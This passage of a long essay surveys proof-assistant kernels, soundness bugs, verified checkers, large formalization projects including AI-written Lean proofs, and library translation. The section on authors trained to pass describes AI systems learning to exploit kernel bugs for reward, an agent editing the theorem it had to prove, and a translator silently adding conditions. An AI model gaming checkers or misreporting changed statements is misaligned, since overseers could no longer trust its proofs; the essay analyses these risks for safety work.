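In response to the Collatz affair, Paulson compared storing proofs so that a second program can check them with driving everywhere with a spare car on a trailer. One day the car breaks down from the strain of pulling the trailer, and the spare doesn't work either. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that got past a proof assistant's kernel.

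Paulson published this on 30 July, and it was out of date by 1 August, when de Moura reported in his postmortem that nanoda caught all of the further mistakes Selsam had found by then. In the table above, nanoda rejected the bogus proof in five of the seven cases with a known outcome. These results are a good argument for a second kernel, but also against multiplying probabilities as if kernels failed independently, since people write them from the same description of the same complicated logic. Carneiro's checker, lean4lean, had the Collatz bug because its code for inductive types was a port of the official kernel's. ammkrn, Bailey's guide to checking Lean proofs, compares several checkers to circles in a Venn diagram, where users trust that the overlap is free of soundness bugs.

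De Moura also answers people who wanted to restrict metaprogramming, which lets Lean users write programs that build definitions and proofs. The Collatz proof relied on it to send an unusual declaration straight to the kernel. De Moura thinks restricting it is misguided, because an attacker could also write Lean's compiled files directly or tamper with memory. The kernel must reject bad input by itself, in its own process, and stored proofs make that possible. Paulson's post doesn't address this. His argument for LCF works well for a mathematician who runs his own scripts, but an LCF system that runs an AI system's proof script is running untrusted code in the same process as the kernel.

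The evidence on kernel size, though, favours Paulson. De Moura is right that the Collatz bug was in the implementation and not the theory, but a simpler theory leaves less to implement. Lean's developers also seem to want a simpler kernel. They have begun renovating the official one, and Arthur Adjedj is working on simpler alternatives. De Moura had wanted a minimal kernel from the start, along with independent checkers that were easy to write.

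The two positions are compatible, since Metamath has both a tiny kernel and stored proofs. Several checkers, written by different people in different languages, verify its main database. But Metamath's users get far less automation and have to spell out much of what Lean computes.

Independent checking of Lean proofs has meanwhile become routine. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public website, runs checkers on a shared set of correct and bogus proofs. Lean Kernel Arena's *sonanoda* gives the results for an experimental variant of nanoda, which rejected all 49 bogus proofs and accepted 100 of the 102 correct ones. Failing to accept two correct proofs is inconvenient but doesn't make the checker unsound. The bogus proofs help catch old bugs that return, but a perfect score on them is little evidence that the checker is free of bugs nobody has thought of.

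### Checkers that come with a proof

One can also prove that the checker itself is correct. Because of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, such a proof always rests on some assumptions, but it can rule out ordinary programming mistakes.

**Candle** is a verified version of HOL Light, and Paulson calls it "the ultimate" choice for soundness. Its developers built on the same HOL4 formalization of higher-order logic that Fallenstein and Kumar used for their self-replacing systems. They wrote the prover in CakeML, a form of ML with a verified compiler, and proved that every theorem Candle presents is true under the semantics of higher-order logic. The proof covers the machine code that runs, so users don't have to trust a compiler.

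**MetaRocq** does something similar for Rocq, whose kernel is a much harder target. The project's members counted about one critical bug per year in the kernel's history. They wrote the rules of Rocq's core logic in Rocq and proved that a new type checker follows them. Their first version left out modules and one form of polymorphism. The proof also assumes that every computation in the logic terminates. Rocq can't prove this assumption because it implies the logic's consistency.

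**Lean4lean** is written in Lean. The abstract of *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that the program can check all of Mathlib, taking 20% to 50% longer than the official kernel. Carneiro's proof that it implements Lean's type theory is still unfinished, and at the time of the Collatz affair the proof of consistency didn't cover inductive types, where the bug was. De Moura says that completing the proof would have revealed the bug, which is plausible.

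*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) presents con-leche as the first Lean kernel that is written in Lean and has a proof of consistency. Claude wrote the program and the proof under close supervision from Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean. The theorem states that every collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. No model makes `False` true, so con-leche can't accept a proof of `False` if the theorem holds and the compiled program behaves as written. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib with about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel, and takes about 100 seconds with eight threads.

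The official kernel checked con-leche's consistency proof, which looks circular. An undiscovered bug in that kernel could in principle have let it accept Claude's proof even if the proof was wrong. Rechecking the proof with nanoda and other kernels reduces that risk. The risk is also lower because people can follow the idea of the proof on paper, since it goes back to Carneiro's model of Lean's type theory. The proof also assumes that the set theory containing the model is consistent.

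A larger worry is that con-leche runs on Lean's compiler and runtime, where the counter overflow and the string fault occurred. Breitner therefore had an AI translate con-leche into Rust and used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. To pass both checkers, a bogus proof would now have to exploit a fault in Lean's runtime and a matching one in Rust's. Since October, users have been able to run the official kernel and four others on their projects with `lake check --paranoid`.

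### Proofs by authors who are trained to pass

For most of their history, kernels had to withstand only honest mistakes. Suppose one wrong proof in ten million triggers a soundness bug. A human author will almost certainly never come across it, but an AI system that makes ten million wrong attempts during training has a 63% chance of triggering it at least once. If the reward depends on whether the checker accepts, training will then reinforce whatever led to that attempt.

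The LessWrong post *Can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug* applies this argument to AI safety. Safety proposals that rely on formal methods need robust tools, because agents that must get past flawed tools to earn their reward will learn to hack them. In the worst case, developers would be training a model to produce convincing false proofs while believing they were training it to prove theorems. As far as one can tell, nobody has reported this happening with a kernel. But earlier sections described weaker versions, in which models exploited loose specifications and an agent edited the theorem it was supposed to prove. The bugs of 2026 show that current models can find faults in a kernel when asked.

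Some Lean proofs are too long for people to check by reading. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, notes that Anthropic's AI-written proof of Fermat's Last Theorem came to 13 million lines of Lean, produced in 11 days. Even running the official checker can be hard. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Kevin Buzzard's blog, describes how Buzzard put that proof in a sandbox, since AI-generated code could in theory delete all his files, and then ran out of memory trying to compile it. Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of RAM. De Moura admits that external kernels can't yet cope with the largest projects, one of which exceeds 50 million lines, so the proofs that are hardest to read are also the hardest to check a second time. He wants checkers that recheck only the parts that have changed.

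For some safety specifications, people can sharply limit what a dishonest author can submit. The certificate for the three-state machine, for example, is only a list of 303 numbers. People can prove the theorem behind its checker once, check the proof with as many kernels as they like, and afterwards accept only lists of numbers from the AI system. The author then cannot send the kernel a strange inductive type. This works only for specifications with such a certificate. A system that has to accept arbitrary proofs, like the self-replacing controller, depends on the whole kernel each time.

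## Large formalization projects and the libraries they left

Nobody has yet published a machine-checked safety proof for an AI system on the scale that ARIA has in mind. But people have verified an operating-system kernel, a compiler and some of the longest proofs in mathematics. In 2026 AI agents wrote three proofs whose first versions were each longer than any library people had built. The main projects are:

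| Project | System | Foundation | Size | Effort | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (operating-system kernel) | Isabelle/HOL | simple types | 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C | about 20 person-years | 2009 |
| CompCert (C compiler) | Rocq | dependent types | 42,000 lines | about 3 person-years | 2009 |
| Amazon's cloud services | TLA+ | set theory | specifications of parts of ten large systems | two to three weeks for an engineer to learn TLA+ | 2014 |
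| Odd order theorem | Rocq | dependent types | about 150,000 lines | 15 people, 6 years | 2012 |
| Kepler conjecture | HOL Light, Isabelle/HOL | simple types | a 300-page proof and its computer calculations | 22 authors, 11 years | 2014 |
| Liquid Tensor Experiment | Lean | dependent types | – | a team of volunteers, a year and a half | 2022 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Lean | dependent types | 13 million lines | dozens of AI agents, 11 days | 2026 |
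| Classification of finite simple groups | Lean | dependent types | 43.1 million lines | dozens of AI agents, 24 days | 2026 |
| Riemann hypothesis | Lean | dependent types | 17 million lines, then 76,000 | a mathematician with Claude | 2026 |

### A kernel, a compiler and Amazon's servers

seL4 is a small operating-system kernel for equipment that has to stay secure. A team in Sydney led by Gerwin Klein proved in Isabelle/HOL that its C code behaves as an abstract specification requires. Of the 20 person-years, about 9 went into tools that later projects could reuse.

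Simple types were enough to describe the kernel, whose state is a record and whose system calls are functions from a state to the possible next states. Much of the work went into more than 150 invariants, such as "every reference points to an object of the right kind". With dependent types, the team could have built some of these into the types. But the kernel breaks some invariants in the middle of an operation and restores them before the end. This is easier to handle when the invariant is a separate predicate, because an invariant built into a type has to hold all the time.

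The seL4 theorem originally assumed that the C compiler was correct. CompCert, by Xavier Leroy, is a C compiler with a proof in Rocq that the assembly code it produces behaves like the source program. Leroy wrote most of it as functions in Rocq's language, proved them correct there, and had Rocq translate them into OCaml. CompCert uses an unverified program to propose which values the processor should keep in its registers, and a verified checker to accept or reject the proposal.

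In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah reported the results of testing C compilers with random programs. Every compiler they tried produced wrong machine code for some programs. The faults they found in CompCert, a partly verified compiler, were in its unverified parts, and about six processor-years of testing found no wrong code from its newest version.

CompCert is a good example of the benefits of keeping programs, specifications and proofs in one language. Doing so doesn't require dependent types, because the CakeML compiler, on which the verified prover Candle relies, has a comparable proof in HOL4.

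Amazon's engineers used TLA+ to check designs before anyone built them. In DynamoDB, a database service, the model checker found a fault that could lose data after a sequence of failures and recoveries. The shortest sequence that exposed it had 35 steps, and design reviews and testing had missed it. Engineers with no background in formal methods got useful results within weeks. This shows that ordinary engineers can write specifications in set theory, which may matter as much for AI safety as proving does. The engineers relied on the model checker, so their experience provides little evidence about proofs in set theory.

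### Long proofs by people

Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture in 1998. The referees said they were 99% certain it was correct but couldn't check everything, so Hales started the Flyspeck project to verify the proof formally.

Most of Flyspeck is in HOL Light. One part, a list of all the graphs that a counterexample to the Kepler conjecture could produce, is in Isabelle/HOL, where Gertrud Bauer and Tobias Nipkow had verified a program that generates them. The main HOL Light theorem is that the conjecture follows from the Isabelle result and hundreds of inequalities, which took about 5,000 processor-hours to check separately. Someone had to copy the Isabelle statement into HOL Light by hand. No kernel checked that step, but the risk was small because the two systems have nearly the same logic.

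The odd order theorem says that every finite group with an odd number of elements is solvable, roughly meaning that it can be built up from commutative groups. Georges Gonthier's team proved it in Rocq and wrote much of the Mathematical Components library to do so. In that library, the groups in an argument are usually sets inside one fixed type, so a group and its subgroups share a single multiplication. Isabelle users do much the same, and Mathlib's contributors later adopted a similar design for graphs. The Rocq proof therefore relies a good deal on a technique that works without dependent types.

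According to Paulson, few mathematicians were impressed by these achievements, because none of the proofs involved the sophisticated objects of mainstream research, such as schemes. The Liquid Tensor Experiment answered this objection. Peter Scholze had spent much of 2019 on the proof it formalized and still had small doubts about it. According to June 2026 slides from Lean, a team led by Johan Commelin verified the proof with only minor corrections, and simplified it, without fully understanding the argument. Scholze called Lean "an assistant in navigating through the thick jungle" of the proof. The project is the strongest evidence from before 2025 that dependent types suit such mathematics, though the team also had Mathlib and many willing volunteers.

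### Three proofs by AI agents

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. The agents succeeded on Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University that records which theorems depend on which and stores each statement separately from its proof. Before agents worked on a statement, others usually checked that it was true as written. This caught several false statements early, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. The agents also adapted 106 files from two earlier Lean projects, one of them led by Kevin Buzzard. Apart from those files, the method does not depend on Lean's logic.

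The classification of finite simple groups lists the building blocks of all finite groups. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof at roughly 15,000 pages by about 100 mathematicians. The formalization exposed mostly minor errors, but 34 departures from the published record were noteworthy. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues say that the formal proof uses a different route to avoid a faulty published argument for one major step, the Unbalanced Group Theorem.

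The odd order theorem allows a rough comparison between AI and human labour. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) reports that an AI system developed mainly at Tsinghua University formalized it and three later theorems from the classification in about seven months, producing 994,000 lines. The system was several times faster than Gonthier's team. Axiom's agents then formalized the whole classification in under a month.

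Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis raised a different problem, since nobody had seen the argument before. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the day after its release. This was quick partly because Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had examined. Two programs confirmed that the new theorem matched that statement exactly, and several kernels checked the proof, so nobody had to decide whether Alpöge or Claude had stated the hypothesis correctly. Safety specifications have no comparable stock of vetted statements, so people will have to examine the statement for each new controller.

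Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a readable one of 300,000. The statements are identical, and the compact edition is more than 200 times shorter than the original.

Line counts are a poor measure of how much mathematics a project contains. theHigherGeometer (2026) pointed to a Lean library of 240 million lines that confirms the Riemann hypothesis only up to a height of 100 million. Building it took over 240,000 processor-hours.

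### How much the foundation explains

All three AI proofs are in Lean, and none of the projects used Rocq, which is more than twenty years older. The two systems have closely related logics, both based on dependent types, so something other than dependent types must explain the difference.

Custom is one reason mathematicians came to use Lean rather than Rocq. Rocq's logic allows users to assume the principle "P or not P", but many preferred constructive proofs, which avoid it. Paulson says this preoccupation hindered Rocq's use in mathematics and left the field to Lean. Chance also played a part. Hales wanted a library of the definitions that modern mathematicians use and chose Lean for it. Buzzard heard about the plan and tried Lean for teaching, and many mathematicians followed.

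The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes a $20 million donation to Carnegie Mellon University in 2021 for a centre focused on Lean. The nonprofit Lean FRO followed in 2023, with funding that included $5 million from Simons Foundation International. It now employs 20 engineers. De Moura says that without this money "it would be impossible to run". By comparison, Isabelle's core library has about 15 active maintainers, according to slides for EuroProofNet, a European research network.

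AI companies then reinforced the lead. A 2025 award citation, quoted in the Lean slides, calls Lean "the de facto choice for AI-based systems of mathematical reasoning". Each company has good reason to choose the system with the most training examples, and its output then adds more.

The foundation may still have mattered at the start. Schemes were fairly natural to define in Lean, whereas Isabelle's users had to work out a method, as they did during ALEXANDRIA. If this drew mathematicians to Lean, and their presence attracted funding, then the logic had an indirect effect that nobody can now measure. Its direct effect on AI agents is also unknown, because nobody seems to have tried a run of this size in Isabelle or Rocq. The closest example in set theory is Urban's formalization of a topology textbook in Megalodon, which is a hundredth as long as the Fermat proof.

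### Five libraries and their rules

Gonthier's project left a library that people still use, and Flyspeck left a similar one for analysis in HOL Light. The legacy of the AI projects is less clear. Anthropic says its Fermat proof isn't yet in a form suitable for Mathlib. The proof contains about 533,000 file-local lemmas and is over five times the size of Mathlib, which contributors have been building since 2017. Reviewers couldn't absorb that much at their present speed. Buzzard nevertheless told Anthropic that AI-written formalizations are now "robust enough to be built upon", since the later layers of the proof rest on earlier ones.

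The established libraries differ as much in their rules as in their contents.

| Library | Foundation | Approximate size | Who decides what goes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib (Lean) | dependent types | 2.5 million lines, 270,000 theorems | reviewers and maintainers, change by change |
| Archive of Formal Proofs (Isabelle) | mostly simple types | 5.3 million lines, 300,000 lemmas | editors, article by article |
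| Mathematical Components (Rocq) | dependent types | far smaller than Mathlib | a small team of developers |
| Mizar Mathematical Library | set theory | more than 60,000 theorems | a library committee |
| set.mm (Metamath) | set theory | more than 40,000 theorems | volunteers who review each other's changes |

**Mathlib** covers most undergraduate mathematics and a good deal beyond it, including algebra, topology, number theory, measure theory and category theory. It had 72,847 theorems and 209 contributors at the end of 2021, according to the Lean community's *2021*. The June 2026 slides give more than 270,000 theorems and 750 contributors. Reviewers try to keep one main definition of each notion, in a form general enough for everyone. Anyone who changes a definition has to repair whatever breaks elsewhere in the library.

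This makes it easy to combine results from different fields, but definitions keep changing, so a project outside Mathlib pins the version it uses. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the proof compiled with version 4.33.1 of both Lean and Mathlib. A safety proof that stays on an old version still counts as a proof, but it can't use new results, and its users may miss fixes to the kernel.

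**The Archive of Formal Proofs** contains mathematics and more computer science than Mathlib, including verified algorithms, programming languages and protocols. Klein and Nipkow founded it in 2004, partly so that Isabelle's developers could see at once what a proposed change would break. By 2025 it had 929 articles by 566 authors. Referees review submissions. The archive tests and maintains every published entry against the current release of Isabelle and keeps older versions of the entries available.

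The Archive of Formal Proofs doesn't require authors to agree on definitions. One of its matrix types stores the dimensions as numbers, while Isabelle's analysis library follows Harrison and represents them as types. Authors who needed theorems about both had to formalize the connection between them. For a specification that has to last for decades, the Archive's promise of maintenance may matter more than Mathlib's uniform definitions.

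**Mathematical Components** is strongest in finite groups, linear algebra and Galois theory, and a companion library covers analysis and measure theory. Rocq's developers test changes to Rocq on this library and many other outside projects, and often send their authors fixes.

**The Mizar library** appears as articles in a journal, but its committee may later rewrite them to remove duplicates or generalise a definition. All articles build on the same axioms of set theory.

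**set.mm** is a single text file. New contributors usually begin in their own section, called a mathbox, and volunteers move results into the main part when other people need them. Its conventions have changed slowly. A checker can be written in a few hundred lines, so somebody could probably still check today's file in fifty years.

Definitions make up a substantial share of these libraries. The Lean community's *Mathlib statistics* counted 107,386 definitions and 220,675 theorems. A specification may depend on dozens of definitions, and its readers have to trust each one.

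### Translating a library by machine

If another library turns out to be better, people may want to move their work to it. This is easiest between HOL systems, because their logics are almost the same. In 2013 Cezary Kaliszyk and Alexander Krauss published a tool that records each step HOL Light's kernel takes and repeats it in Isabelle's kernel. A table matches HOL Light constants to their Isabelle counterparts. Users don't have to trust the tool, because Isabelle's kernel checks every step.

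Isabelle's users nonetheless moved most of Harrison's analysis library by hand. A machine translation delivers theorems without readable proofs, so people can't easily repair or generalise them. It also keeps the original's design, whereas rewriting the proofs let the Isabelle developers state many results for type classes instead of only for vectors in `real^N`. Paulson jokingly credits the many formalisations he took from HOL Light for the areas where Isabelle has surpassed it.

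Dedukti is a more general tool for the same job. It is a small language with hardly any logic of its own. Users describe a logic in it by declaring the logic's symbols and some rules for rewriting expressions. For instance, a rule may turn "a proof of P implies Q" into "a function from proofs of P to proofs of Q". Once two logics have such descriptions, programs can translate proofs between them, provided the proofs use only what both logics can express.

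In 2024 Frédéric Blanqui presented a program that automatically translates HOL Light proofs into Rocq through Dedukti. At first, the translation gives Rocq a copy of HOL Light's natural numbers that is unrelated to Rocq's own, so the imported theorems cannot be used with Rocq's numbers. Blanqui and colleagues proved by hand that many of the copied types and functions match Rocq's, and the program then substitutes Rocq's versions everywhere.

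Moving proofs from a stronger logic to a weaker one is harder. In 2018, François Thiré did this for an arithmetic library that ends with Fermat's little theorem, written in Matita, a relative of Rocq. Thiré removed the features that simple type theory lacks, then exported the proofs to several systems, including PVS and Lean. This worked because arithmetic can be proved without those features. A theorem about everything of type `Machine` would need them, because that type contains other types.

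### Iris moves from Rocq to Lean

*Iris in Lean* (de Medeiros, Soeser and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on libraries that people want to keep developing. Iris is a framework for proving that programs work even when several threads share memory. In its logic, P ∗ Q means that P and Q hold of separate parts of the memory, so a thread that changes only the part P describes can't make Q false. Dozens of people had built Iris in Rocq over more than a decade.

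De Medeiros and colleagues made the move because they wanted Lean's facilities for writing new tactics, its automation and the mathematics in Mathlib. They also hoped for more speed and a chance to reconsider old design decisions. These reasons concern Lean's tools and library and have little to do with its logic.

Even so, small differences in the logic forced the team to redesign parts of the framework. The Rocq version relies on setoids, and its algebra folder contains 149 declarations that some operation respects an equivalence. Lean's main rewriting tactics work only with equality and "if and only if", so a faithful copy would have forced users to apply each equivalence by hand. The team used quotient types instead. This takes extra code, about 90 lines for one important construction, but ordinary rewriting then works everywhere. Iris in Rocq might be able to do something similar by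 assuming extra axioms, but Rocq libraries are generally expected to avoid them, so part of "setoid hell" is due to custom.

Universes caused another difficulty. A statement in Iris may begin "for all x of type A", where A can be almost any type. In Rocq, higher universes include the lower ones, so the developers could define "for all" once, at a high level. In Lean, the same definition would cover only the types at one level. The team found a definition that uses sets of propositions and mentions no universe. One of the maintainers of the Rocq version has since proposed the same change to that version.

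The Lean version now covers the core of Iris except for one feature, and more than 80% of the logic for its example programming language. To keep the two versions aligned, the team labelled Lean definitions with the names of their Rocq counterparts, and a program reports when the list is out of date. They consider long-term coordination an open challenge because the Rocq version is still growing.

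The move soon helped with reasoning about probabilistic programs. A team of AI agents took a few days to port Total Eris, an Iris logic for programs that make random choices. People then extended it to programs that draw random real numbers, using Mathlib's measure theory. They proved that an algorithm for sampling from the normal distribution is correct and stops with probability 1. The earlier logic in Rocq was built without measure theory and couldn't be used to prove that the algorithm stops.

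An attempt to move Iris to Isabelle/HOL has gone less well. It uses generated code to get around the dependent types and assumes a central fixed-point theorem as an axiom, although its developers say a proof is possible. These difficulties seem to come from the foundation, but the Isabelle version is also only a prototype, while a large group worked on the Lean version for several years.

### What can go wrong when definitions differ

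If AI systems can translate readable proofs as easily as Paulson believes, few choices of proof assistant are final. The shortened Riemann proof suggests that translation may not even be necessary, since an AI system can write a new proof of the same statement. That rewrite stayed within Lean, however, so the statement and its definitions didn't have to change.

The work needed to change systems therefore depends on how many definitions have to move. The 303 numbers in the three-state machine's certificate can be used in any system. A specification that uses only standard mathematics has to be restated, and its proof redone, in a system whose library covers the same mathematics. Moving a framework like Iris takes years, though AI agents may shorten that considerably. Moving between versions of one system can also take a lot of work. When Mathlib moved from Lean 3 to Lean 4, a program produced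 the first drafts, but contributors still had to finish the port themselves, which they did in 2023.

The more serious danger is that a translation succeeds but changes the statement's meaning. Mathlib's general definition of "prime" counts −3 as a prime integer, because −3 can't divide a product without dividing one of the factors. Isabelle's `prime` excludes −3 because it allows only positive integers. The sentence "an integer and its negative are never both prime" is therefore true in Isabelle and false with Mathlib's definition. An AI system that has to prove a false translation might add a condition that makes it provable, without reporting the change.

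Division carries the same risk. If somebody translated the proof of `AtMostDouble reckless` from Lean to a set theory that leaves division by zero unspecified, the proof would fail. That failure would be useful, but it wouldn't occur if the translator also copied Lean's definition of division.

A translation from Lean to Isabelle can also lose a safety condition. A translator that replaces the type `Controller` with plain functions from states to actions has to add the condition `admissible`. Without that condition, an AI system searching for a safe controller may well find the one that always cools.

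Within one proof assistant, people can guard against such errors by proving that the two definitions agree, as Blanqui and colleagues did. No kernel can directly compare a definition in Lean with one in Isabelle, because each accepts only its own language. Somebody must first translate one of them, and the translation could contain the mistake. Testing the Isabelle version helps. With three states, a program can try all 27 functions from states to actions and confirm that only the careful controller passes.
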